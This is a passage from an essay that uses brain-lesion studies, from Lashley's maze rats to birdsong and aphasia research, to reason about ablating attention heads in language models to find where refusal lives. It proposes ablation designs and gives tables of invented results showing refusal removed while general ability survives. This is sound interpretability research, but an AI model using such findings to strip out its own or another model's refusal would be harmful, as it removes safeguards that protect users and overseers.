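E = 38.39 × e^(0.0698 L)

On this curve, errors double with roughly every additional 10% of the cortex destroyed. They found no size below which a lesion was harmless, and attributed earlier signs of such a threshold to chance in small samples.

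To compare areas of the cortex, Lashley and Wiley used only rats whose damage lay almost entirely in one area. Each group had lost about 16% of the cortex on average. Rats with lesions in the motor, touch and visual areas averaged 154, 173 and 157 errors respectively, and those with lesions in the auditory area averaged 92. All four groups did much worse than normal rats. The auditory group's lower average probably reflected a real difference, though the difference was not statistically reliable. Lashley and Wiley called their data "inconclusive" on whether the areas were exactly equivalent.

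These results support Lashley much better than the retention data do, but they concern how fast a rat learns. Ablating a head in a trained model is closer to testing retention, because the model has already learned refusal and cannot relearn it while its weights are fixed. So the retention data, which Thomas called into question, are the part of Lashley's evidence most relevant to refusal.

Individual rats also differed greatly from the averages. One that had lost 44.2% of its cortex made 99 errors in the common maze, while another that had lost 19.9% made 468. Lashley and Wiley list 14 rats that did far better than expected from their lesions, and could match almost every one with a rat that had a nearly identical lesion and a poor record. They considered whether different animals might use different parts of the brain to learn the maze, which would be a case of degeneracy, but knew of no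 direct evidence for it.

### Other explanations for the rats' performance

A rat can find its way through a maze by sight, touch, smell or the feel of its own movements. The psychologist Walter Hunter and the physiologist Ivan Pavlov both argued that this could explain Lashley's results if each sense has its own place in the cortex. Destroying the area for one sense would leave the rat with the others, so no single lesion would abolish the habit, and larger lesions would do more harm because they removed more kinds of cue.

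Lashley answered that depriving rats of their senses did much less harm than damaging the corresponding cortex. Tizard reports that learning survived both blinding and the cutting of pathways that carry the sense of movement. But she also describes experiments that favour Hunter and Pavlov. Finley removed about 10% of the cortex, all of it in the visual area, and found that the rats learned mazes in the dark as well as normal rats. Pickett trained blind rats in a maze they had to solve by the feel of their movements, and found some loss after lesions at the front of the cortex but little after lesions of the visual area. Tizard thought that reconciling the findings would require further experiments.

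Lashley's lesions may also have been less exact than his diagrams suggest. Gruevska (2022), in *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology*, describes how the Dutch physiologist Frederik Buytendijk repeated the experiments and objected to Lashley's heated instrument. Its heat could kill or disable cells it never touched, so the functional damage might extend beyond what a microscope revealed. Buytendijk concluded that the method could neither prove nor refute localisation in a brain as small as a rat's. Imprecise lesions would make brain regions look more alike than they are, which favours equipotentiality. After surgery, Buytendijk's rats also moved abnormally and reacted too strongly or too weakly to noise, so some maze errors may have had little to do with memory.

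The remaining explanation is that much of the memory lay below the cortex, where Lashley was not trying to cut. He and Wiley checked whether accidental damage there had produced the effect of lesion size. When they excluded rats with significant damage below the cortex, the correlations hardly changed. This rules out accidental damage as the cause, but it leaves open whether intact structures below the cortex supported the habit in rats that kept it.

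*The Emergent Engram* (Devan, Berger and McDonald, 2018) recounts that Robert Thompson, a friend of Lashley's, suspected that Lashley had been looking in the wrong place. Thompson made lesions in structures below the cortex, summarised the findings of more than 120 articles in two books, and had more success than Lashley in localising memory. If Thompson was right, Lashley's rats resembled network C, in which the researcher did not remove the component that mattered.

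Lashley's conclusions became more modest in one respect. *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001) summarizes his 1950 view that memories are "distributed within functional areas of the cortex", which leaves room for differences between areas. An encyclopedia entry, *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, quotes him as saying that the work had discovered "nothing directly of the real nature of the memory trace".

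The criticism refutes the claim that a lesion's location does not matter for remembering Maze III, but several of Lashley's other findings survive. Larger lesions do more harm, damage to any of the cortical areas he compared slows the learning of a complex maze, and these studies found no cortical site whose loss alone erased the habit.

### Cells that carry a memory

Lashley could remove pieces of cortex, but he could not select the cells that had been active when a rat learned the maze. Researchers can now select such cells in mice, and they look among them for the engram, the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain.

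Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) describe their method in *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*. Active neurons switch on a gene called *c-fos*. In the mice they used, this activity also makes a neuron produce a light-sensitive channel, unless the animal's food contains the drug doxycycline. The researchers took the mice off the drug, gave them electric shocks in one box, and then put them back on the drug. Only cells active around the time of the shocks then carried the channel, and the researchers could switch those cells on with blue light.

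They applied this method to the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus where about 2% to 6% of cells are active in any one setting. When they used light to activate the tagged cells in a different box, where nothing bad had happened, the mice froze as if afraid. Mice did not freeze if their tagged cells came from a visit without shocks, or if they had a shock memory but their tagged cells came from a harmless box. Activating a small, specific set of cells was therefore enough to trigger the memory.

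Ramirez and colleagues also cite experiments in which other researchers disrupted recall of a fear memory by killing or silencing a sparse set of cells in the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. Devan and colleagues describe work in which one memory involved cells in the hippocampus, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. The prefrontal cells became more important with time, while those in the hippocampus became silent.

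Devan and colleagues doubt that tagging captures a whole memory. Switching tagged cells on or off also affects the regions they connect to, so the behaviour may depend on much more than the tagged cells. These experiments also mostly concern fear rather than maze learning. Still, the experiments show that a memory can depend on few cells but involve several regions, which is easy to overlook if "localised" and "distributed" are the only options.

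Such an arrangement could produce mass action. Suppose that a memory depends on 5% of the cells in a region, scattered evenly through it. A lesion that destroys 20% of the region will destroy about 20% of those cells, so the loss depends on the lesion's size and not its location, as Lashley found. But a researcher who could pick out the right cells would remove the whole memory by destroying only 5% of the region.

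### Two tests for models

Lashley's principles suggest two tests of whether refusal is distributed over attention heads. If mass action holds, the number of heads removed should matter. If equipotentiality holds, their identity should not. Together they imply that the refusal score after an ablation depends only on how many heads the researcher removed:

score after ablating set S = f(number of heads in S)

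To test whether refusal weakens as more heads are ablated, a researcher would repeat the random ablation described earlier with sets of increasing size, drawing many sets at each size. The researcher could easily misread the results by looking only at averages. In the earlier network A, 100 of 1,024 heads contribute 0.2 each, while in network C one head supplies the full score of 20. Ablating a quarter of the heads at random removes, on average, a quarter of the contributions in A, and it removes C's one important head in a quarter of the draws. The average score is therefore 15 in both networks, and the two averages stay equal however many heads are ablated.

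| Heads ablated at random | Average score in A and in C | Draws in which A still refuses | Draws in which C still refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 15 | Nearly all | 75% |
| 512 | 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 768 | 5 | Almost none | 25% |

A falling average therefore does not show that refusal is distributed, for the same reason that Lashley's correlations did not show that the location of a lesion was irrelevant. The spread between draws is more informative. With 512 heads ablated, the score in A is between about 8 and 12 in most draws, while in C it is always either 20 or 0.

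To test the effect of identity, a researcher holds the number of heads fixed and changes which heads are in the set. Random sets are not enough, because they tend to contain a similar mixture of heads. In network A, random sets of 60 heads contain about six contributors and lower the score to around 19, while a set of 60 contributors lowers it to 8, and the model complies. Refusal in A is spread over many heads, but it is far from equipotential, since more than 900 heads do not contribute at all. To detect this, the researcher has to choose some sets by what the heads do, as engram researchers choose cells by their activity, and compare them with random sets of the same size.

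The sets should also match in how many heads they take from each layer, because heads in early layers affect more of the later computation than heads in late layers. To rule out gibberish, the researcher should check that the model can still answer harmless questions.

Thomas's table is a reason to vary both how many heads are removed and which ones in the same experiment. Removing under 5% of the cortex had no detectable effect even in the region that mattered, and removing over 11% had none when the damage was elsewhere, so a researcher who tested only one lesion size or one location could have found no effect. The smallest lesion in Lashley's retention data took 4.5% of the cortex, more than twice the share that Srivastava and Panda's 20 heads would make up in LLaMA-3-8B. A share of heads is not equivalent to a share of cortex, but a test of mass action in a model would have to remove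 far more than 20 heads, and continue until refusal or ordinary language broke down.

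## How brains keep a function after damage

Lashley retested his rats ten days after surgery. The rest of the brain could have changed in that time, so a rat that still knew the maze may have been running it in a different way. Researchers can now also silence a brain area for a few hours, test the animal straight away and then let the area recover. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews both approaches. Muscimol, a drug that suppresses nerve cells, takes full effect within about 10 to 20 minutes of injection. After a permanent lesion, the animal needs a few days to a few weeks to recover before testing. Silencing an area sometimes causes a severe deficit even when a permanent lesion of the same area does not.

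### Two routes for eye movements

Monkeys, like people, look around with saccades, quick jumps of the eyes from one point to another. Electrical stimulation can trigger saccades from the frontal eye field, in the cortex of the frontal lobe, and from the superior colliculus, in the midbrain. Schiller, True and Conway (1979), in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, destroyed one or both of these areas in monkeys. Losing just one area, whichever it was, caused only subtle deficits, while losing both left the monkeys without control of their saccades.

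In the test described in Schiller's fuller 1980 report, monkeys with their heads fixed picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board while the researchers recorded their eye movements. After frontal eye field lesions, monkeys tended to neglect the side of space opposite the damage and made fewer saccades to targets away from the centre of their gaze, but they recovered almost completely in two to four weeks. After collicular lesions, they fixated less accurately and made fewer and slower saccades. These deficits were milder but showed little recovery. Monkeys that had lost both areas could no longer aim their eyes accurately at a target, and they hardly improved with time. According to MIT's *The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements*, they still took and ate the apple, so they had not lost interest in it.

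Someone who had destroyed only the frontal eye field and tested the monkeys a month later would have found almost nothing wrong. Saccade control depended on two specific areas, but this person could easily have concluded that it had no particular location. This resembles network B, the toy model in which either of two heads can supply the whole refusal score.

But the two routes are not interchangeable. According to MIT's account, monkeys still made no express saccades, the fastest kind, ten weeks after a collicular lesion. Schiller and Chou (1998), in *The effects of frontal eye field and dorsomedial frontal cortex lesions*, used a harder test, in which monkeys had to look at two or more targets that appeared at slightly different times. On this test, frontal eye field lesions caused large, long-lasting deficits. The apparent recovery in the earlier work had depended partly on an easy task.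 A model's apparent robustness may similarly depend on testing it with flagrantly harmful requests.

Temporary silencing gave further reason to doubt that the routes are independent. Bell and Bultitude describe an experiment in which researchers silenced the colliculus with the anaesthetic lidocaine and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the routes were independent, the stimulation should still have moved the eyes, but it failed to in about half of the cases, and in the others the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. Bell and Bultitude infer that one route can make up for the loss of the other only after the brain has had time to reorganise.

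The comparison is not exact, because stimulating the cortex directly differs from letting a monkey look for food, but drug injections into the frontal eye field support the same inference. Dias and colleagues found in 1995 that the injections' immediate effects were much larger than the long-term effects of surgically removing the area. So the frontal eye field normally does a good deal that other areas can take over later.

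Hearing provides a clearer case of two areas that can compensate for each other from the start. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* (Slonina, Poole and Bizley, 2022) discusses an experiment on the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area called the dorsal zone. Researchers had often attributed large deficits in locating sounds to the loss of the primary area, but deficits of that size appeared only when the experimenters silenced both areas at once. They did this by cooling the tissue, which takes effect within minutes and so leaves little time for reorganisation.

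Joint lesions can also mislead. Bell and Bultitude recount that Mortimer Mishkin removed the amygdala, the hippocampus or both from monkeys that had learned to recognise objects. Removing one had a mild effect and removing both had a severe one, which seemed to show that each structure could compensate for the loss of the other. But Mishkin's surgery also damaged the cortex next to them. Later researchers reproduced the deficit by damaging that cortex alone, and found no deficit when they destroyed the amygdala and hippocampus with a toxin that spared the cortex. Ablating two heads in a model does not damage neighbouring heads, but it does disturb the residual stream more than ablating one, so a joint ablation needs to be compared with ablations of random pairs.

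### Birdsong without Nif

The risk in these cases was concluding too much from a null result. Experiments on birdsong show that a deficit can be just as misleading. A male zebra finch learns a single courtship song and needs a brain area called HVC to produce it. HVC receives excitatory input from several other areas, including one called Nif.

For *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues first destroyed Nif on both sides of the brain in five birds. The birds did not sing on the first day, but when they started again two days after surgery, their songs were much the same as before, which suggests that Nif has no role in singing. The researchers then silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds. These birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs broke down into the variable, unstructured sounds that young birds make when they begin to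 learn, which suggests that Nif is essential. The same dose had no effect when the researchers injected it just above Nif and closer to HVC, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

To explain the conflict, Otchy and colleagues recorded activity in HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side with an electric current. The main analysis used the four of 11 birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Background activity in HVC immediately fell sharply, then recovered over the following hours. Some of the birds' first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day their songs were reliably normal. By the third day, HVC's activity pattern during song differed from the original by no more than the usual drift in such recordings.

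They also simulated HVC as a chain of neuron groups, each triggering the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons did not reach their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped partway. When the simulated neurons adjusted their thresholds to compensate for the low activity, it reached the end of the chain again. The simulation correctly predicted that birds would briefly sing more slowly and break off more songs early.

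Otchy and colleagues call an area like Nif permissive for a behaviour, because the behaviour suffers if input from the area suddenly stops, even though that input carries no information the behaviour needs. An instructive area provides information or computation that the system cannot get elsewhere. Silencing Nif ruined the song by pushing HVC out of its working range. The birds with lesions on both sides did not sing while HVC was readjusting, so they cannot have relearned the song through practice.

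Two experiments make it unlikely that another input replaced Nif in supplying the details of the song. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, Trusel, Zuo and colleagues (2025) destroyed Nif in six birds, along with two other areas that send excitatory input to HVC and one that feeds into the song pathway after HVC. Song quality dropped only temporarily. These birds still had input from the thalamus, but when the researchers silenced the thalamic area in other birds in the middle of a song, the birds finished the song and then had trouble starting another.

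Otchy and colleagues found a similar conflict in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Injecting muscimol into the motor cortex severely disrupted the skill, but rats with much larger permanent lesions performed normally when first tested five to ten days later. One rat that had both treatments was impaired by the lowest dose of muscimol but had no deficit ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex.

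Zero ablation of an attention head can lead to the same mistake. Later layers may rely on a constant that the head supplies, as in Nanda's example. If so, removing the constant may stop the model from refusing, even though the head was only permissive. The model cannot readjust over two days as HVC does, but a researcher can repeat the experiment with mean ablation, which leaves the constant in place.

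### Decisions without area LIP

Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex, track the evidence as a monkey decides where to look. Katz and colleagues silenced LIP and found no effect on decisions, and another group found only a small bias. Researchers had expected monkeys to decide badly without LIP because its activity matches the decision so well.

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) suspected that other areas had compensated, as they report in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They trained two monkeys to judge whether a cloud of moving dots was drifting left or right, and two others to judge which of two flashed targets had appeared first. All four answered with a quick eye movement to the left or right. The researchers mapped the relevant part of LIP in one hemisphere of each monkey and silenced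 it, using muscimol in three monkeys and a drug that acts on a genetically introduced receptor in the fourth. They silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the earlier studies and tracked the monkeys' choices trial by trial.

In the first 100 trials, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than before. Across the sessions with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first right about 60% of the time when the correct answer was on that side, and 80% to 100% of the time when it was on the other. The gap gradually shrank and had almost disappeared by trial 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from session to session. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but its drug dose varied between sessions, which could have hidden one.

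Recordings showed that LIP stayed silent throughout each session. At the end of the experiment, the researchers offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and both strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side. The monkeys had therefore compensated on the task they were practising but still showed the effects of the silencing outside it.

These results help explain the earlier nulls, because averaging over a long session can hide a temporary effect. Suppose the accuracy gap between the two sides starts at 30 percentage points and falls steadily to zero over 500 trials. It averages 27 points over the first 100 trials, but only 5 points over a session of 1,500. Jeurissen and colleagues also suspect that the earlier studies silenced only some of the relevant neurons, and that the moving patterns used by Katz and colleagues may have given monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence.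 They conclude that a negative result does not rule out a causal role for the silenced tissue.

The researchers could not tell what had taken over. It might have been the surviving part of LIP, LIP in the other hemisphere, or other areas whose neurons respond similarly, such as the frontal eye field.

### Three kinds of compensation

A brain can keep a function by using a parallel route that was already active, switching to a dormant one, or relearning the task through practice. In *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*, Sajid, Holmes and colleagues (2021) note that switching can be instant if the alternative route works equally well, but takes longer if the animal has seldom used it. Switching and relearning are therefore not always clearly distinct.

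| Kind | Time needed | Experiment that reveals it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel route already running | None | Damage or silence both routes together | Primary auditory cortex and dorsal zone |
| Dormant route brought into use | From moments to about a day | Test immediately after silencing, then restore the area and silence it again | Visual cortex in mice; possibly LIP |
| Relearning | Days or longer | Test early, then withhold practice or feedback | Partial damage to HVC |

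Recovery after a Nif lesion does not belong in the table, since no other area had to take over Nif's function. Recovery after damage to HVC itself is different because it seems to involve relearning. *Auditory-Dependent Vocal Recovery in Adult Male Zebra Finches*, by Thompson, Wu and colleagues, reports that birds with partial HVC lesions recover their song in about a week and that this recovery depends on hearing, which suggests that the birds use what they hear to correct their song. Compensation within HVC can also take much longer. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports that the song took 30 to 90 days to return after a large share of HVC's inhibitory neurons were permanently muted. Some HVC activity was still abnormal after the song had recovered, so normal performance does not show that the system is working as it did before.

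A dormant route and a readjustment like HVC's are the hardest cases to tell apart, because in both the animal fails at first and then recovers. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to distinguish them. They trained 13 mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex (V1) in three stages.

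1. They silenced V1 briefly, on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They silenced V1 for the whole of every session. By the first full day of this, the mice had largely recovered.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

The mice did not cope with brief silencing of V1 in the third stage, which suggests that areas that depend on V1 had not simply adjusted to losing its input. Such an adjustment might have worn off overnight, when V1 was working normally, but then the mice should also have started each session of the second stage badly. Instead, they performed about as well as at the end of the previous session. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally use V1 for this task and can switch to another route when it is continuously unavailable.

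Continuous silencing reduced average firing in V1 by only 76%, so the mice might have learned to use the activity that remained. However, seven other mice recovered much of their ability in the week after the researchers destroyed V1, which shows that other areas can support most of the task. Those lesions also caused many cells in the visual part of the thalamus to die, so the loss of V1 may not fully explain the deficit that persisted.

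Whether compensation begins may also depend on how completely an area stops working. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice could tell tones apart again within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but did not recover in that time when the researchers silenced it with light. Slonina and colleagues suggest this may be because other areas keep treating the leftover activity in a silenced region as usable input. In simulations by Sajid, Holmes and colleagues, completely disconnecting the usual system led the model to use the alternative, while partial damage to both systems had a much worse long-term effect. Because the alternative was also damaged in the second case, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial damage, but it fits the idea that a faulty signal can be harder to work around than a missing one.

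The meaning of a null result therefore depends on when the animal is tested. An animal that performs normally weeks after a lesion could have compensated in any of the three ways, but one that performs normally within minutes of complete silencing has had no time to relearn the task. Ablation is more like the second case because a model with fixed weights cannot relearn refusal. However, a parallel or dormant route could still explain why refusal survives.

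## Double dissociations in patients and in artificial networks

A null result is more informative when the same lesion clearly disrupts another task, because the disruption shows that the lesion did real damage. Neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation when a lesion impairs one task and spares another. The two tasks may depend on different parts of the brain, or the impaired task may just be harder.

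Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, give the example of a person with a damaged knee, who may walk normally but have trouble running because running strains the knee more. Lashley found a similar pattern in rats. Davies, in *Double Dissociation*, quotes Lashley's 1930 report that lesions of more than 15% of the cortex seriously disturbed a complex maze habit, while lesions of up to 50% did not affect the habit for a simpler maze. This doesn't mean that rats have a separate region for complex mazes.

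In 1955, the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed ruling out difficulty as the explanation by looking for a second lesion, in a different place, with the opposite effect. If one lesion impairs task A but not task B, and another impairs B but not A, the result is a double dissociation. Difficulty alone cannot explain it, since A would have to be both harder and easier than B. Teuber wrote that this pattern was needed for conclusive proof of specialised regions. Davies thinks it falls short of proof and is evidence for separate parts only to the extent that they explain it better than the alternatives do.

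### Two patients with opposite reading problems

Brain damage can impair people's ability to read some kinds of words more than others. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes two such patients, PW and CAV. PW had much more trouble with abstract words, while CAV had more trouble with concrete ones, such as "milk" and "tree".

| Patient | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
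|---|---|---|
| PW | 67% | 13% |
| CAV | 36% | 55% |

Neither patient read either kind of word normally. Malharin and colleagues note that many researchers still accept such uneven impairments as a double dissociation, but these cases need a further check. Performance on two tasks that rely on the same resource can decline at different rates as that resource is lost. A patient with light damage might score 90% on the first task and 70% on the second, while a patient with heavy damage scores 30% and 50%. Each patient is better at a different task, although both tasks use the same resource. Neuropsychologists call this a resource artefact.

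In this example, the first patient outscores the second on both tasks. PW and CAV pass the check because PW read more of the concrete words and CAV read more of the abstract ones. A natural conclusion would be that the brain has separate systems for concrete and abstract words.

### Plaut's reading network

Plaut (1995) showed in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* that this conclusion need not follow. He analysed an artificial network that he and Tim Shallice had built to read words aloud by way of their meaning. Letter units fed a layer of hidden units, which fed 98 units representing features of meaning, such as "living" or "made of metal". Another hidden layer converted the meaning into sounds. The meaning units also exchanged signals with ten "clean-up" units, which corrected slightly wrong patterns of features.

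The network learned 20 concrete and 20 abstract words, in pairs that differed by one letter, such as "tart" and "tact". Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average, and abstract words had 4.7. After training, the network read all 40 correctly. Removing connections at random then had opposite effects at two places in the network, shown here as averages over 50 lesions of each kind.

| Connections removed | Concrete words read correctly | Abstract words read correctly |
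|---|---|---|
| 20% of those from letter units to hidden units | 53% | 25% |
| 70% of those from meaning units to clean-up units | 28% | 43% |

These results resemble the scores of PW and CAV, but the network has no separate stores for concrete and abstract words. *Commentary on Thomas* points out that standard neuropsychological reasoning would have inferred a separate module for each. The network uses both sets of connections for both kinds of word. Because concrete words have more features, they engage the clean-up units more strongly and withstand damage to the path from the letters better. Abstract words get less help from the clean-up units, so they depend more on that path but are less impaired when the clean-up fails.

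The amount of damage also mattered. With only 20% of the connections to the clean-up units removed, the network read 79% of each kind of word correctly. Anyone who had tested only that lesion would have found no dissociation, and might have concluded that the clean-up units were equally important for both.

Plaut warned about single cases too, because lesions of the same size can have different effects. According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage to either place in his network could produce either deficit, although damage to each place usually produced a particular one. They repeated the experiment with a simpler network, in which letter units connected directly to meaning units and the meaning units connected to each other. They trained ten versions, made ten copies of each, and randomly removed 10% to 80% of one set of connections.

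Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually impaired abstract words more than concrete ones. But at every level of damage, some of the 100 copies of the network did worse on concrete words. Two patients could therefore show a double dissociation after equal damage to the same set of connections. Damage among the meaning units almost always impaired concrete words more.

Some of these opposite cases may be due to chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single mechanism, and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. With enough random lesions, a few will happen to hit connections that matter more for one task, and a few will hit connections that matter more for the other. For the same reason, a pair of ablations chosen from hundreds because their effects looked opposite would be weak evidence of separate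 mechanisms.

### Whether double dissociations survive in larger networks

Another concern is the size of these networks. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network with 16 hidden units on the 256 possible eight-digit strings of zeros and ones. The rule, which applied to 224 of them, was to copy the string. The 32 exceptions began with four zeros or four ones, and for these the network had to change each zero to a one and each one to a zero in the last three digits. Removing one hidden unit produced errors on 50% of the exceptions but only 0.9% of the rule-following strings. Removing another produced errors on 50% of the rule-following strings and 25% of the exceptions.

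Bullinaria and Chater noted that a few units strongly influenced the output without performing any identifiable function of their own, even though this result looks like evidence for separate mechanisms for rules and exceptions. In later work, they found that such double dissociations became single ones as they made the networks larger and more distributed.

Bullinaria explains why. The input to each output unit is a sum:

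input = (weight 1 × activity of hidden unit 1) + (weight 2 × activity of hidden unit 2) + …

In a network with 30 hidden units, positive and negative terms largely cancelled out, so many single terms were larger than the whole sum. Losing one of them could push the output in either direction. With 100 hidden units, very few terms were that large, so losing any single term had little effect.

Which items fail first then depends mainly on how well the network learned them. In a network that learns to read aloud, practice on "dint" also improves "tint", while practice on "pint" makes "tint" worse. The network learns regular words like "tint" faster and more securely, so damage anywhere tends to affect irregular words like "pint" first. This produces a single dissociation, always in the same direction. Bullinaria found that avoiding the artefacts of small networks can take tens or hundreds of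 times as many hidden units as the task requires.

He later found an exception to his own conclusion. He trained a distributed network with 100 hidden units, presenting irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones so that frequent practice offset their irregularity. Light damage then affected mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. He could produce a double dissociation that passed the check for resource artefacts by using the right amounts of two types of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. This required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, but he points out that languages have a similar balance, because irregular words tend to survive only if people use them often.

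Bullinaria does not dispute Plaut's results, and he agrees that the two places Plaut damaged are not modules in the conventional sense. He attributes the double dissociation to their different contributions to the two kinds of word. He thinks the remaining disagreement is about whether to call such places "modules", and suggests that researchers avoid the word. His view seems right for the average effects in Plaut's network, but it leaves open how to interpret opposite deficits after damage to a single set of connections, which Malharin and colleagues observed only in a small network.

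Transformers have far more components than any of these networks, but a single component can still contribute a lot. In the toy model of refusal, one of network C's 1,024 heads supplies the whole score. The residual stream is also a sum, so researchers can apply Bullinaria's check to a real model by comparing each head's direct contribution to refusal with the total.

A double dissociation can also hide what a component does. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, trained a network with nine hidden units on logic problems and removed one unit at a time. Removing one unit made the network fail on "if … then" problems but caused no errors on "not both … and" problems, and removing another had the opposite effect. In the intact network, however, the first unit responded to both kinds of problem. The lack of errors on "not both … and" problems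 after its removal therefore did not show that it had no role in them.

### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Several recent studies have lesioned language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage. The two best-known forms of aphasia are a classic double dissociation. Broca's patients could not speak but understood language fairly well, while Wernicke's patients could speak but understood little.

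*Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) describes lesions of units associated with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in two models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many sub-networks for each token. On a clinical test of aphasia, these targeted lesions did more damage than random lesions of the same size. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions were hard to tell apart, while in OLMoE the Wernicke lesions lowered the score faster. The researchers took this as a sign that ordinary models like OLMo represent language in a more distributed way.

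The random lesions are a useful control because they show that it matters which units are lost. But a faster fall in one overall score shows only that one lesion is more damaging. A double dissociation would require two scores, each lowered by a different lesion and largely unaffected by the other. The similar results in OLMo also do not show that language is distributed, since two lesions that shared many units would have similar effects.

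Such overlap occurs in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), which compares 13 pairs of lesions. Each pair has one set of heads chosen to imitate Broca's aphasia and one chosen to imitate Wernicke's. Across all pairs, the two sets shared 517 heads, about three times the 165 expected by chance. In one model, the Wernicke lesion was a single head that also belonged to the 578-head Broca lesion, so the pair does not meet Teuber's requirement that the two lesions be in different places. Lesions that imitated one form of aphasia on one language task rarely did so on another.

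In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared damage to attention with damage to the MLPs. They zeroed some or all of the weights in one component at a time, in five models with about a billion parameters each, and had another language model check the outputs for 21 symptoms. They matched the lesions by model, layer and share of weights removed. Attention lesions produced at least one symptom in 56.8% of outputs, and MLP lesions in 59.4%. The kinds of symptom differed more. MLP damage tended to make the text vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage did more harm to fluency and to the sound structure of words.

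The two symptom profiles differed by only 3.73 percentage points on average, or 8.05 when the researchers zeroed all of a component's weights. This pattern suggests that attention and the MLPs contribute differently to language. Both kinds of damage produced a wide range of symptoms, so neither aspect of language depends on one component alone.

Roll and colleagues also found a null result that disappeared with a larger lesion. In a seven-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and damaging pairs of components had little effect. But when they zeroed a quarter of the weights in one type of MLP matrix across several layers, 41% of outputs became stuck in repetition. The same treatment of one type of attention matrix had this effect on only 2% of outputs.

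How researchers measure damage can introduce a dissociation. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, lesioned models that mainly made errors of meaning seemed to correspond to different brain lesions from models that mainly made errors of sound. But the researchers had matched errors to brain lesions using data from stroke patients, whose errors already followed this division. They caution that the dissociation may come from the patient data rather than from how the language model is organised.

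In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a design closer to a true double dissociation. In six multilingual models, they identified parameters important across languages and parameters especially important for English, Chinese or French. They zeroed the top 1% of one set at a time, then tested how well the models' internal activity predicted brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language.

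Lesions specific to one language mainly weakened predictions of brain activity in native speakers of that language. Because lesions for different languages had different selective effects, difficulty alone is an unlikely explanation. However, predicting brain activity is different from using a language, so the result does not directly show that the models lost the ability to use one language and kept another.

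Cui and colleagues lesioned the shared parameters and, as a control, random parameters. The shared lesion reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%. In one model, it also raised perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would fail almost any language test, so its failure on a particular test is weak evidence of where the tested ability was located. Likewise, if an ablation stops a model from refusing by reducing its output to gibberish, the loss of refusal is weak evidence of where refusal was located.

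### What a double dissociation for safety would need

A double dissociation for safety would require two ablations, one that removes refusal but spares general ability, such as solving maths problems, and one that does the reverse. Some studies of safety heads report something like the first, with less refusal but little loss of helpfulness. That result alone could just mean that refusal is more fragile than general ability. Developers usually add refusal late in training, with relatively few examples, so a model may learn it less securely than its other abilities.

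The second ablation is needed to rule this out, but it is harder to design. A model has to understand a request to recognise that it is harmful, so an ablation that destroys language will also destroy any meaningful refusal. The researcher would have to target an ability that refusal does not need, such as arithmetic. It is also necessary to test harmless requests, because a badly damaged model might produce "I cannot help with that" whatever the user asks. The results might look like this:

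| Ablation | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 3% | 80% |
| First set of heads | 10% | 2% | 78% |
| Second set of heads | 93% | 4% | 15% |
| Random heads | 94% | 3% | 77% |

These invented results pass the check for resource artefacts, since the model refuses more harmful requests after the second ablation than after the first, but solves fewer problems. The random row should summarise many draws, each with the same number of heads from each layer as the targeted sets. The researcher should also choose the heads using one collection of requests and problems and test them on another, because a lesion that works on one task may not work on another.

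Even this result would not show that the first set of heads is a safety module. Suppose refusal and maths each need a score of at least 10. One set of heads, P, adds 14 to the refusal score and 6 to the maths score, while another set, Q, adds 6 to refusal and 14 to maths.

| Ablation | Refusal score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20, refuses | 20, solves the problem |
| P | 6, complies | 14, solves the problem |
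| Q | 14, refuses | 6, fails |

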